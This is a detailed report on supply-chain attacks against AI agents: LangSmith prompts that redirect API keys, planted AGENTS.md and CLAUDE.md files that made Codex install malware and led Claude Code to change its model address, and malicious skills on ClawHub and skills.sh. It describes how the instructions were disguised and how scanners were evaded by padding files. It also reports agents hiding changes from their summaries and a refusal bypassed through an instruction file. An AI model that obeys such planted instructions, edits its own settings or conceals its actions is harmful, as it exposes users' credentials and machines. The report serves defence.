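The publisher of postmark-mcp leaked users' email by adding a line of code. A shared prompt or an instruction file contains no program, but an attacker can still use either to steal credentials. In 2024, Noma Security found that anyone could publish a prompt in LangChain's public library that sent its users' API keys to a server the publisher chose. In 2026, Forever Security found an instruction file on a customer's computer that had led a coding agent to try to install malware. Its researchers then wrote a similar file that stole login tokens without installing anything.

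A program that uses a hosted language model needs the provider's web address and a key or login token, which it sends with every request to identify the customer. If someone changes the address, the program sends the key to the new address instead. The server there can copy the request, forward it to the real provider and return the real answer, so the user notices nothing. Encryption doesn't help, because the program's encrypted connection is with the wrong server.

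### AgentSmith: a prompt with its own server address

LangChain makes software for building applications on language models. Its LangSmith platform, where developers test and monitor these applications, includes Prompt Hub, a public library of prompts. An entry can include settings as well as text, so many entries work as ready-made agents. One setting, Proxy Provider, let the author choose any model server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Its legitimate use was to test a prompt on models from different suppliers.

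Noma's researchers, Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal, found that this setting stayed attached when an author shared the agent, and they named the flaw AgentSmith. The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack. If a user finds a shared agent for summarising contracts, clicks "Try It" and uploads a contract, the contract and the user's OpenAI key go to the server that the agent's author chose. Security Magazine's *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (2025) adds that Noma showed how the server could impersonate the model, so an attacker could alter the summary as well as read the contract.

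Reading the prompt would not have exposed the attack, because the prompt's text could be harmless. The model couldn't have prevented it either, because the program uses the address before the model receives anything.

A user who cloned the agent into a company's workspace also copied the address, and every later use leaked more data. With the stolen key, the attacker could run up the company's bill, use up its quota and perhaps reach data the company had uploaded to OpenAI.

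Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, LangChain fixed it on 6 November, and it became public in June 2025. It scored 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity scale. The attack was a researchers' demonstration, and Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

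BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* reports LangChain's statement that the flaw was limited to public sharing in Prompt Hub and affected "only users who actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts". This describes the flaw's reach fairly but is a weak defence, because people visit a public library to use other people's prompts, and these users had no reason to suspect that a prompt would redirect their keys.

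LangChain's fix added a warning when someone clones an agent with a custom proxy, and a permanent banner on the agent's page. Users must still judge whether the proxy's address is safe, and a company's legitimate gateway can look much like an attacker's server. A stricter rule would forbid sending a saved key to an address that came with someone else's prompt. Users would then have to enter a key themselves to use that server.

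Eighteen months after the fix, the same kind of redirection reappeared in another part of LangChain's software. LangSmith's software library lets developers fetch prompts from the hub directly into their programs. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582*, the library created the software objects that a downloaded prompt described, using the publisher's settings, instead of treating the prompt as plain data. A publisher could therefore set the model's address and receive the traffic of any program that fetched the prompt. Safety's *PyPI* (2026), an advisory dated 13 May, lists versions of the langchain package before 0.3.30 as affected.

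OSV also warns about prompts from the developer's own organisation. An attacker with a leaked LangSmith key can alter one of these prompts, and programs that fetch it will load the altered version without further warning.

### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security sells software that monitors agents on company computers. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* (Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, 22 October 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package, on a customer's machine. The agent was working in the Downloads folder, and an AGENTS.md file there contained the instruction to install the package. Forever stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

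The file targeted OpenAI's Codex and looked like engineering guidelines. According to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the installation step came near the end, disguised as tool setup to complete before the user's task.

Weizman and Samet replayed the file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and installed the package from npm before starting its assigned task, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would start the attacker's program, in any project. Deleting AGENTS.md would not undo the change.

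A web page can put such a file in Downloads because browsers can save files there without asking. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says that Chrome, Edge and Firefox can do this, and reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration that delivered a harmless file. Forever's test page saved its file as the visitor left. A user can prevent this by setting the browser to ask where to save each download. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't apply that check to text files.

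Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. In its summary for security leaders, Forever describes websites that drop such files and adds that "we caught it on a real customer's machine". Forever did catch an agent obeying a planted file, but its test shows only that a website could have delivered the file. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assume that a browser picked it up from a compromised site. TechRadar also writes that the file ordered the agent to steal session tokens, but that instruction was in a different file, which the researchers wrote for Claude Code.

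The attack also requires someone to start an agent in Downloads, and Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. About half of Forever's customers sometimes run a coding agent in that folder, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. Forever's customers may not be typical, and the number of starts is hard to interpret without the total number of sessions. But Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* mentions a plausible reason to run agents there, which is to sort or analyse downloaded files.

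### Why the long document worked

Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. They told Help Net Security (*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*) that a short request to install a package gets refused, and that the file's 13 KB length and mundane tone helped it succeed.

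This makes sense if the model's response to an instruction depends partly on the surrounding text. Guidelines for a software project often include setup steps, so a demand to install an unfamiliar package stands out less there than on its own. However, Help Net Security reports no test that varied length and tone separately, so either one alone might have been enough.

An agent may also accept instructions in a file after refusing them in conversation. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* summarises a report by the security company Check Point on an intruder who used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies. When Claude refused to take part, the intruder put instructions for penetration testing into a CLAUDE.md file, and later sessions followed them. The intruder was directing their own agent, so the case doesn't involve a poisoned component.

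Help Net Security, Clubic and Playtech give Forever's success rate but not the number of attempts or the model version, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is or whether it holds for current versions. The figure also covers only one file from one attacker, so broader tests across many models are a better guide to how often agents comply.

### A changed address in Claude Code

Weizman and Samet then tried Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. Their CLAUDE.md file asked the agent to save a small settings change, which it described as the address of the company's internal gateway. Many companies route traffic through a gateway, so the request was plausible. The change set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which determines where Claude Code sends its requests, to a server the researchers controlled.

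Claude Code saved the change in about half of the tests, and its later requests sent the user's login token to that server. When the researchers sent a captured token to Anthropic's real service, it accepted them as the victim, so they had taken over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

The server could also pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands with its sandbox turned off, because the agent acts on the replies it receives. This would happen the next time Claude Code started in that folder. The file also asked the agent to start a helper agent, which connected through the new address immediately. In roughly one test in five, this let the researchers run code without waiting for a new session.

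The results for Codex and Claude Code aren't a fair comparison of the two products because the files differed in wording and purpose, and the researchers counted a program running as success on Codex but a saved setting as success on Claude Code.

Blocking every outside address except Anthropic's would have kept the token from reaching the researchers' server. Preventing the agent from editing its own settings would have stopped this attack and the one on Codex, even if the model had tried to follow the file's instructions.

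### Whether the vendors have anything to fix

Weizman and Samet argue that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. Clubic reports that both vendors advise users to start agents in the project's own folder, although Help Net Security and TechRadar credit the researchers with the advice to avoid the Downloads folder.

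OpenAI took a similar view of an earlier report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious software package that wrote its own AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised package.

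That reasoning is sound for NVIDIA's scenario, since the malicious package could already run code. It doesn't apply to the Downloads attack, where the web page could only save a text file and the agent did everything else.

In a related dispute, Forever reported that the browsers built into several coding tools let a local file read the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because users must first agree to trust a project folder, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Weizman replied that everyone agrees to trust the folder because the tools are unusable otherwise, so the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". However, Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed a day after Forever's.

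Weizman is right that people will approve a prompt they see in every new project. The trust prompt covers a whole folder and appears before the user knows what the agent will do there. A separate approval prompt when an agent tries to change its model's address would appear less often and be easier to judge, provided it showed the new address. Claude Code normally needs a person's approval for a change like this, so vendors can do more than Weizman and Samet's argument implies.

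Anthropic has also treated some redirections as flaws. Check Point found that an attacker could route a developer's Claude Code session through the attacker's server and capture keys, and ETN reports that a fix is available. Jerry (2026), in *CVE-2025-59536*, rates the flaw's severity at 5.3, compared with 8.8 for AgentSmith, although both flaws let an attacker take a victim's key.

### Settings to review like code

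A change to any of these settings can give an attacker control over later sessions:

| Setting | Where it appears | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model address or proxy | ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL in Claude Code's settings, the model settings in a LangChain prompt | Keys or tokens, the user's data and control over replies |
| Tool servers | Codex's config.toml, Claude Code's .mcp.json | A program that starts with the agent |
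| Start-up commands | Hooks in .claude/settings.json, tasks in .cursor/tasks.json | Code that runs without the model |
| Confirmation and sandbox options | The agent's settings and launch options | Fewer obstacles to every other attack |

Tenable points out that teams rarely review settings files as carefully as their code, and that a poisoned file has the same structure as a clean one and differs only in the command it names. In a real attack described by Google Cloud, a folder presented as a coding challenge contained a tasks.json file that fetched and ran code from GitHub, and security scanners missed it for several days. Worms that spread through software packages have also written themselves into agents' settings.

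PromptArmor showed that a configuration file in a trusted folder can make Codex run a command that installs a credential-stealing package. It also warned that the user's trust in the folder still applies if the hostile file arrives in a later update, so reviewers need to review every change to these files.

Settings files can leak credentials even if no attacker has altered them. According to ETN, Check Point found that 428 of about 46,500 published software packages accidentally included a local Claude Code settings file. About one in thirteen of those files contained working npm credentials or keys for GitHub or Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

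Forever advises users to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on, and to read any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file they didn't write before starting an agent near it. Anyone who finds a planted file should check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers and addresses, and replace the login token.

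## Malicious skills on ClawHub

Forever Security found the planted AGENTS.md file on one customer's computer. The attack on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, was much larger. In late January and early February 2026, a handful of accounts uploaded hundreds of skills that posed as trading tools, video downloaders and software updaters. Most told the user to first install a supposedly missing program, which was malware. Koi Security (2026), which had exposed postmark-mcp, named the campaign ClawHavoc.

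### OpenClaw and its registry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through ordinary chat apps. Peter Steinberger created it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after a trademark request, and soon renamed it again to OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, the project passed 100,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) in January 2026 and 250,000 by March.

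ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills when it launched in January, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Koi Security counted 2,857 at the start of February and more than 10,700 by 16 February.

Almost anyone could publish on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, found that in early February the only restriction was that publishers needed a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenClaw kept the rule in its documentation, explaining that it "slows down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors". But an attacker only has to register an account and wait a week, and the rule did not stop one account from uploading hundreds of skills.

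OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports no sign of any security scanning of uploaded skills. Its researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes, and many of the hostile instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

### From a plausible name to an infostealer

*From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal, 2026) analyses a skill called Yahoo Finance. The account that uploaded it, hightower6eu, published more of the malicious skills than any other. VirusTotal checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, but none flagged the skill because its folder contained almost no code.

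Its instructions required a program called openclaw-agent, which sounds like a part of OpenClaw. On Windows, the user had to download a ZIP archive from a stranger's GitHub account, open it with the password "openclaw" and run the program inside. The password prevented automated scanners from inspecting the archive. On a Mac, the instructions linked to an installation script on a code-sharing site.

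Koi Security traced the Mac version of the attack and found the same file as VirusTotal. The script was a command for the user to paste into Terminal, the Mac's command line. It first printed the web address of a supposed set-up wizard but never contacted that address. It then decoded a string of apparent gibberish into a second command, which fetched another script from the attacker's server. That script downloaded a program, removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files so it can check them, and started the program.

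The program was Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer that its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. AMOS collects passwords from the macOS keychain, browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, SSH keys and documents. Cryptocurrency traders are obvious targets for it, and about a third of the ClawHavoc skills offered cryptocurrency tools.

### Where the person was deceived and where the agent was

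The skill's name and professional-looking documentation first deceived the user into choosing it. The false prerequisite could then deceive either the user or the agent, because both might read the same instructions. Antiy compares the campaign to ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to paste a harmful command to fix an invented problem, and treats the user as the only one deceived.

Trend Micro, another security company, showed that the agent could be deceived as well. It tested a closely related skill that sent the agent to a website for a program the skill falsely listed as required. OpenClaw opened the site, read the installation steps and left the model to decide whether to follow them. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o, a much older model, sometimes installed the program silently and sometimes kept asking the user to install it. In the second case, the user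 heard the false requirement from an assistant they trusted.

Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so its test can't establish a refusal rate. The test does show that the model used could determine whether the attack went further.

The last deception on a Mac again targeted the user. Once running, AMOS displayed a fake dialog box asking for the login password. It also requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, which some OpenClaw users had probably granted already. Even an agent that obeyed every instruction could not have supplied a password it didn't know, so a user who became suspicious at this point could still have limited the theft.

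A sandbox around OpenClaw would have contained the malware if the agent ran the command, but not if a user pasted the command into their own Terminal. Pinning the skill would have done little, because its first version was already malicious and, as Unit 42 points out, the attacker could replace a download hosted on a code-sharing site.

Koi Security also found six malicious skills outside the main campaign, three of which needed no false prerequisite. Two offered a working search tool for Polymarket, a betting site, with a single malicious line about 180 lines into the code. When the agent ran a search, that line gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The third posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold keys for paid AI services, to an outside address. The agent ran this code as part of the task the user had requested, and neither the user nor the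 model detected anything wrong, but egress control on the agent could still have blocked the theft.

### Why the totals differ

Reports on the campaign give several totals for the malicious skills, and the first three came out within a week of each other.

| Malicious skills | Counted by | Date in 2026 | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 341 | Koi Security | 1 February | All 2,857 skills listed at the time |
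| 386 | OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Uploads by seven accounts |
| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | Packages ever published, including removed ones, by 12 accounts |
| 824 | Koi Security | 16 February | Findings to date, as the registry passed 10,700 skills |

Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills is the easiest to interpret because it comes from an audit of the whole registry on one date. It amounts to about 12% of the skills audited. Koi attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. The other six are the three described above and three that used a fake "AuthTool" program. OpenSourceMalware treats the AuthTool skills as part of the same campaign because they fetched their malware from the same server.

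OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 came two days later, while uploads were still arriving. It includes only the skills the researchers found, with no total to compare it to. The report is also inconsistent about what the figure includes. The text describes 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and a separate group of 386 from 31 January to 2 February, but the table reaches 386 by adding up seven accounts, including those behind the earlier uploads. Elsewhere, the report marks at least one of the counted skills, a Tesla tool, as not malicious.

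Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, which keeps skills after moderators remove them. Two accounts explain about nine-tenths of the gap between this total and OpenSourceMalware's. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, where OpenSourceMalware had counted 354, and another 390 to an account that OpenSourceMalware did not list. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills that remained after the clean-up gives a meaningless percentage, because most of the malicious packages had already been removed. Tencent presents the 1,184 as ClawHavoc skills released in late January, but Antiy's count runs to 5 February and includes the betting and weather tools that Koi Security kept separate from the campaign.

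All four totals count uploads, many of which were copies. For example, hightower6eu published 28 versions of an auto-updater whose names differed only in a random ending. The copies gave the attacker more places in the search results, and moderators had to remove every copy.

The totals also don't show how many computers the attackers infected. OpenSourceMalware attributes almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu's 354 skills, or about 20 each. As with postmark-mcp, some of those must have come from automated scans. Download figures could also be false. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw that let a publisher push a skill to the top of its category's download ranking. ClawHub fixed it after Silverfort reported it on 16 March. The ranking did attract real users, though. Silverfort's test skill ran 3,900 times in six days.

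### The fake "clawhub" skill

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill named clawhub, after the registry itself. An account called zaycv published it, claiming it was the official command-line tool for managing skills. The skill promised "advanced caching and compression", which would appeal to developers who found the existing tool slow. The publisher of postmark-mcp had likewise taken an obvious name that was unclaimed on npm.

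The skill told Windows users to open a password-protected archive and Mac users to run a command from a code-sharing page, as in the Yahoo Finance skill. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who had published the first tool-poisoning demonstration and now worked at Snyk, identified it on 2 February, when its page showed 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it the next day, but later that day Beurer-Kellner's colleague Aleksei Kudrinskii found it again under the name clawdhub1. The new copy had almost 100 installations and was still available when Snyk published its warning on 4 February.

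Removing the skill did little to hinder the attacker, who had hosted the malware and the pages that delivered it elsewhere and needed only to upload the same text under another name. Snyk tells users to look for both names under the zaycv account, which suggests that ClawHub had deleted the skill but left the account open. Closing the account would have forced the attacker to use another that was at least a week old. Reserving every name close to "clawhub" for the registry's own staff would have prevented this disguise.

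Trend Micro reports that the code of 39 skills it studied remained in ClawHub's GitHub repository after moderators had removed them from the website, and that such skills also appeared on other sites, including skills.sh. Unit 42 found that some malicious auto-updater skills had scheduled a recurring job that kept the attacker's connection open, so deleting the skill from a machine where it was already installed might not cut off the attacker.

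### ClawHub starts screening

Steinberger first responded by adding a reporting button. According to Antiy, ClawHub hid any skill that three different users had reported, and each user could have 20 active reports. That would work for a single bad skill but not for mass uploads. Hiding the 354 skills that OpenSourceMalware attributed to hightower6eu would have required at least 54 people to have active reports at the same time.

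On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub bundled each new skill into an archive and sent it to VirusTotal, whose Code Insight feature uses Google's Gemini model to summarise what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also had every active skill rescanned daily, in case a clean one had changed.

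OpenClaw warned that the scans were "not a silver bullet" against harmful instructions in ordinary language. But the method suited ClawHavoc. Code Insight had already flagged the Yahoo Finance skill because its instructions made the user run a program from an unknown source. Every antivirus program had missed the skill.

ClawHub also built its own scanner, ClawScan. The first version was an agent running on OpenAI's Codex that looked for agent-specific risks listed by OWASP, a security non-profit.

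### Five skills that passed

Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main screening tools, and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Unit 42 does not present that count as an estimate of how many others remained.

Two of the five reused the ClawHavoc method, changing only the malware and the server. An account published them on 17 May as Mac assistants for TradingView, a site for share and currency charts. They listed a false prerequisite and sent the agent to a page with a command that installed a Mac infostealer. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. This is the most worrying of Unit 42's results, because the false prerequisite had appeared in more than 300 skills in February and was the best-known attack on the registry by May.

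The third skill, omnicogg, claimed to connect an agent to Reddit, Spotify, GitHub and other services. Its README contained a "MacOS install" command that downloaded AMOS, followed by 22 MB of meaningless characters, which made the file thousands of times larger than a typical README. This padding hid the command from the scanners by making the file too large for them to process.

David Cohen (2026) disclosed omnicogg on 6 March in *Anatomy of a Deception*, an analysis for the software company JFrog. The skill's publisher had uploaded it to ClawHub 19 days earlier, about a week after the VirusTotal scans began, and it showed more than 5,000 downloads by the time of the disclosure. Koi Security's scanner, Clawdex, rated it harmless. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner missed the command and gave only a moderate warning about the skill's broad access to accounts.

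Cohen explains that scanners limit file sizes to control costs, and therefore either skipped the README or cut it short before reaching the command. Skipping is more likely, because Unit 42 found the command at the start of the file, where a scanner that read even the first page would have seen it. People also had trouble checking the file, because it could crash a browser and one website that displays skills left it off its list.

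The skill was still available in mid-May, more than two months after Cohen's report. By then VirusTotal rated it clean, and ClawScan's audit was under review. The size trick explains why the scanners missed the skill at first, but not why it stayed up after a researcher had publicly described the attack.

### Skills that made money in other ways

The other two skills did not install malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and told the agent to always use the supplied links, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.

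The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet to launch a new token together. The operator bought the token first, at the lowest price, and could sell once outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for genuine demand. A malware scan would find nothing wrong with either skill, because the harm lay in who benefited from the agent's actions.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

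### NVIDIA's scanner and the limits of the verdicts

On 1 June, OpenClaw conceded that agent skills deserved their reputation for being insecure, and announced that it had added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated and actual behaviour. Its findings don't block a skill. ClawScan now receives them together with VirusTotal's result and a check for dangerous code patterns, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious before ClawHub lists it. ClawHub also attaches a Skill Card to each skill, which lists its publisher, its origin and ClawScan's findings.

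OpenClaw published scan results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. SkillSpector raised findings on almost half of all the skills but on only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious, whereas VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. OpenClaw reasonably concludes that the scanners detect different risks and that a model should weigh their results. However, the figures don't show how often ClawScan is right. It receives the other scanners' results before it decides, and any malicious skill it missed would count as clean. It had already missed one of the TradingView assistants.

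A suspicious rating is also of limited use in choosing a skill, because more than a third of the registry has one. Many useful skills need broad access to accounts or files, so a user who avoided every skill rated suspicious would lose much of what ClawHub offers. Users who got used to the warning could easily ignore it on a dangerous skill.

In July, OpenClaw released *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source tool that people can run on a skill before they install it. ClawHub has since added a scanner from Tencent, but OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's guide for users, says that its audits "are not a guarantee that a release is risk-free". The guide also says that ClawHub rejects any skill containing compiled Python files, which Tencent's scanner can't read, until Tencent fixes the problem. If ClawHub had applied the same rule to files that were too large to scan, it would have rejected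 omnicogg in February.

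## Skills that turned malicious after gaining installs: the Paperclip clones

The ClawHavoc skills were malicious from the day their publishers uploaded them. In July 2026 an attacker tried a slower method on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attacker listed exact copies of genuine skills, let them collect installs for six days, and then added instructions that made agents run an infostealer. The skills stayed malicious for about three weeks. During the same period the attacker also published the infostealer in two PyPI packages. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other in under one hour.

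The main account of the campaign is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity's fix, a free tool that runs a skill in a sandbox to see what it does, is also a sales pitch. However, public malware records independently confirm the PyPI part of Zenity's account, including the address of the attacker's server.

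### From clean copies to theft

Paperclip is an open-source program for coordinating the work of AI agents, and its developers publish skills that teach agents to use it. On 2 July, a GitHub user called karli-paperclip registered a web domain that misspelled the product's name, created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai (the genuine one is paperclipai), and copied the whole project into it.

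On 5 July, skills.sh first showed installs for the copied skills, including 2,264 for one of them. The site lists any public skill that people install with its command-line program, so the attacker did not have to submit anything. The skill files were still identical to the genuine ones, so a reviewer that day would have correctly found them harmless.

On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to another part of the copied project, the server that agents contact when they use Paperclip. Whenever an agent asked the server to list, open or create a company (the unit into which Paperclip organises its work), the server also called a new function whose name suggested routine logging. This function downloaded a program from the attacker's domain, started it in the background and deleted it a minute later. The function ran once in each folder and hid any errors. People who had installed only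 the skills were not yet at risk, but anyone who ran the copied server was.

On 11 July, the attacker turned the skills themselves malicious by adding the same setup document in seven places. An Internet Archive copy of skills.sh from that day shows the skills at number eight on its trending list, with 7,800 installs for the leading one and 46,600 across six.

On 30 July, the attacker added a script, named to look like usage reporting, that ran automatically whenever someone installed the copied project's packages. The attacker also moved the server's download to a second address. Late on 1 August, Zenity's researchers were testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk when they noticed the family, which was still trending. Vercel and GitHub removed it on 2 August.

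### How the setup document hid the instruction

The attacker exploited the staged loading of skills, in which an agent opens secondary files only when a task requires them. The cloned skills' main files still described ordinary tasks, and their new instructions sent the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Anyone who read only the main file would have seen a pointer to installation help, and an agent that already had Paperclip running had no reason to open the document.

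In some skills, the hostile text was one step further away. The planning and agent-management skills referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the setup document. Someone who inspected only the planning skill would not have found the command.

The setup document read like normal installation notes. The attacker wrote that the "only supported" way to install Paperclip was from the copied project and warned agents not to use the genuine npm package, which gave an agent that knew the usual method a reason to avoid it. One of the installation commands fetched encoded text from an address that looked like a server's status check, decoded it into a program, then ran and deleted the program. It also turned off the check that confirms a server's identity.

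The ClawHavoc skills listed a made-up prerequisite, whereas Paperclip's skills do require Paperclip. An agent that asked whether installing the program served the skill's purpose would therefore have concluded that it did. The command was unusual because it disabled identity checks, which installers rarely do, and deleted a program straight after running it, which they have little reason to do. Zenity Labs' test agents received the malware by following these documents, but the report doesn't name the models or give how often they complied.

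An agent that rejected the suspicious command could still have infected the machine by following the rest of the document and installing the copied project. The project's server code contained malware from 6 July, and from 30 July the installation script ran the malware automatically. In either case, the malware could run without the model approving it.

Zenity Labs also describes a reference file in the Paperclip skill that instructed agents to treat skills.sh as the "source of truth" for skills and not to convert its links to GitHub links. The researchers count this among the attacker's tricks, but the attacker had copied the entire project, and the report doesn't show whether the genuine file already contained the same instruction.

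Comparing the GitHub repository's owner with the account Paperclip's developers use would have revealed the copy on any day of the campaign. Pinning the skills to their text of 5 July would have kept out the setup document. A sandbox that hid the user's home folder would have protected most of the credentials but left the project's own files exposed.

### What the infostealer looked for

The downloaded program was a conventional infostealer. It checked 108 locations on Windows and 127 on Unix systems and macOS, where 71 were in the user's home folder and 56 were in the folder where the agent was working.

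| Type of credential | Examples of what it searched | What a thief could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote login | SSH keys and settings | Log in to the user's other machines |
| Cloud accounts | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare settings | Use or delete servers and data |
| Source code | Git, GitHub and GitLab logins | Read or change private code |
| Package publishing | npm, PyPI and RubyGems settings | Release tampered packages |
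| Containers and infrastructure | Docker, Kubernetes, Terraform and Pulumi settings | Change or shut down running services |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, MySQL, Snowflake and Databricks settings | Read or alter stored data |
| Website and app hosting | Vercel, Netlify, Firebase and Supabase settings | Alter a live site or app |
| Other secrets | .env files, shell start-up files, files named "secrets" or "credentials" | Use whatever keys the project depends on |

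The program combined the contents of these files with the user's Git name and email address and some details of the machine, then uploaded everything to an address that looked like a feedback form. For files over 5 MB it recorded only the size.

The list of targets does not include browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, which the ClawHavoc malware collected. The attacker was evidently interested in developers and the machines that build their software. Zenity Labs writes that the targets also included the settings of AI coding tools, but none of the paths listed in its report is specific to such a tool.

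### What 1.7 million installs means

By the time Zenity Labs found the skills, their install counters added up to more than 1.7 million, though the lab stresses that this total doesn't represent unique users.

The 1.7 million installs probably include heavy double counting. On 11 July, the total for six skills was almost exactly six times the figure for the leading one, and by August individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each. The counts would stay this close if most people installed the whole set with one command, which would add one to every skill's count. In that case, the 1.7 million corresponds to roughly 300,000 installations of the set.

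Even 300,000 installations could come from far fewer machines. According to skills.sh's *Privacy* page, the site removes duplicate installs only within each hour, using a fingerprint based partly on the network address. A build machine that reinstalled the skills hourly would add 24 to each counter every day, and about 450 such machines could produce 300,000 installs in the four weeks that the skills were listed. Vercel discards the fingerprints after each hourly count, so the published totals can't be converted into a number of users. The totals also omit some real installations, because users can turn off reporting.

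Not every installation led to theft. People who installed the skills before 11 July had clean copies unless they later updated them. Even with a malicious copy, the agent had to follow the setup document or run the copied Paperclip project. Zenity Labs observed the attacker's server only from 16 to 21 July, so the server may not have been delivering the infostealer at other times.

The attacker may have inflated the install counts too. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports that people began trying to do this within days of the site's launch. The 2,264 installs on 5 July were a lot for a three-day-old copy from an unknown organisation, but the count doesn't show whether they came from bots or confused users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* acknowledges, despite its headline, that Zenity could not say how many people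 fell victim.

### Two PyPI packages that researchers caught

The attacker also imitated Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser. In mid-July the attacker published a skill under a look-alike GitHub organisation. The skill told agents to install a package called browser-use-headless, which the attacker uploaded to PyPI on 13 July.

The package was a copy of a working browser tool with the infostealer added to one file. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026) records that about 90 blank lines separated the code that stole data from the ordinary code above it, so someone who stopped scrolling too early could miss it. The infostealer ran as soon as a program loaded the package, and it also took every environment variable. Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski each reported the package in under two hours.

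On 20 July, the attacker uploaded a second, more carefully disguised package, paperclip-ai. The code in its public GitHub repository was harmless, but the repository's automated workflow sent PyPI a different file, which the attacker had uploaded by hand. The workflow published through PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, the same kind of safeguard that Nx adopted on npm. This safeguard offers no protection when the attacker owns the workflow. Mańkowski reported the package within the hour. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), a copy of the public record from 21 July, assigns it to the same campaign as the first package.

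These times measure how quickly researchers identified the packages, not how long people could install them. Both packages had recorded downloads until 26 July, and Zenity Labs doesn't explain why. Automated copying by mirrors or researchers could account for some of these downloads.

The attacker responded by moving the paperclip-ai package to GitHub, outside the view of researchers who monitor PyPI. According to Zenity Labs' file records, a version of the skills' setup document was directing agents there by 30 July. Skill users could therefore still get the malware ten days after Mańkowski reported the package.

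### What PyPI had that skills.sh lacked

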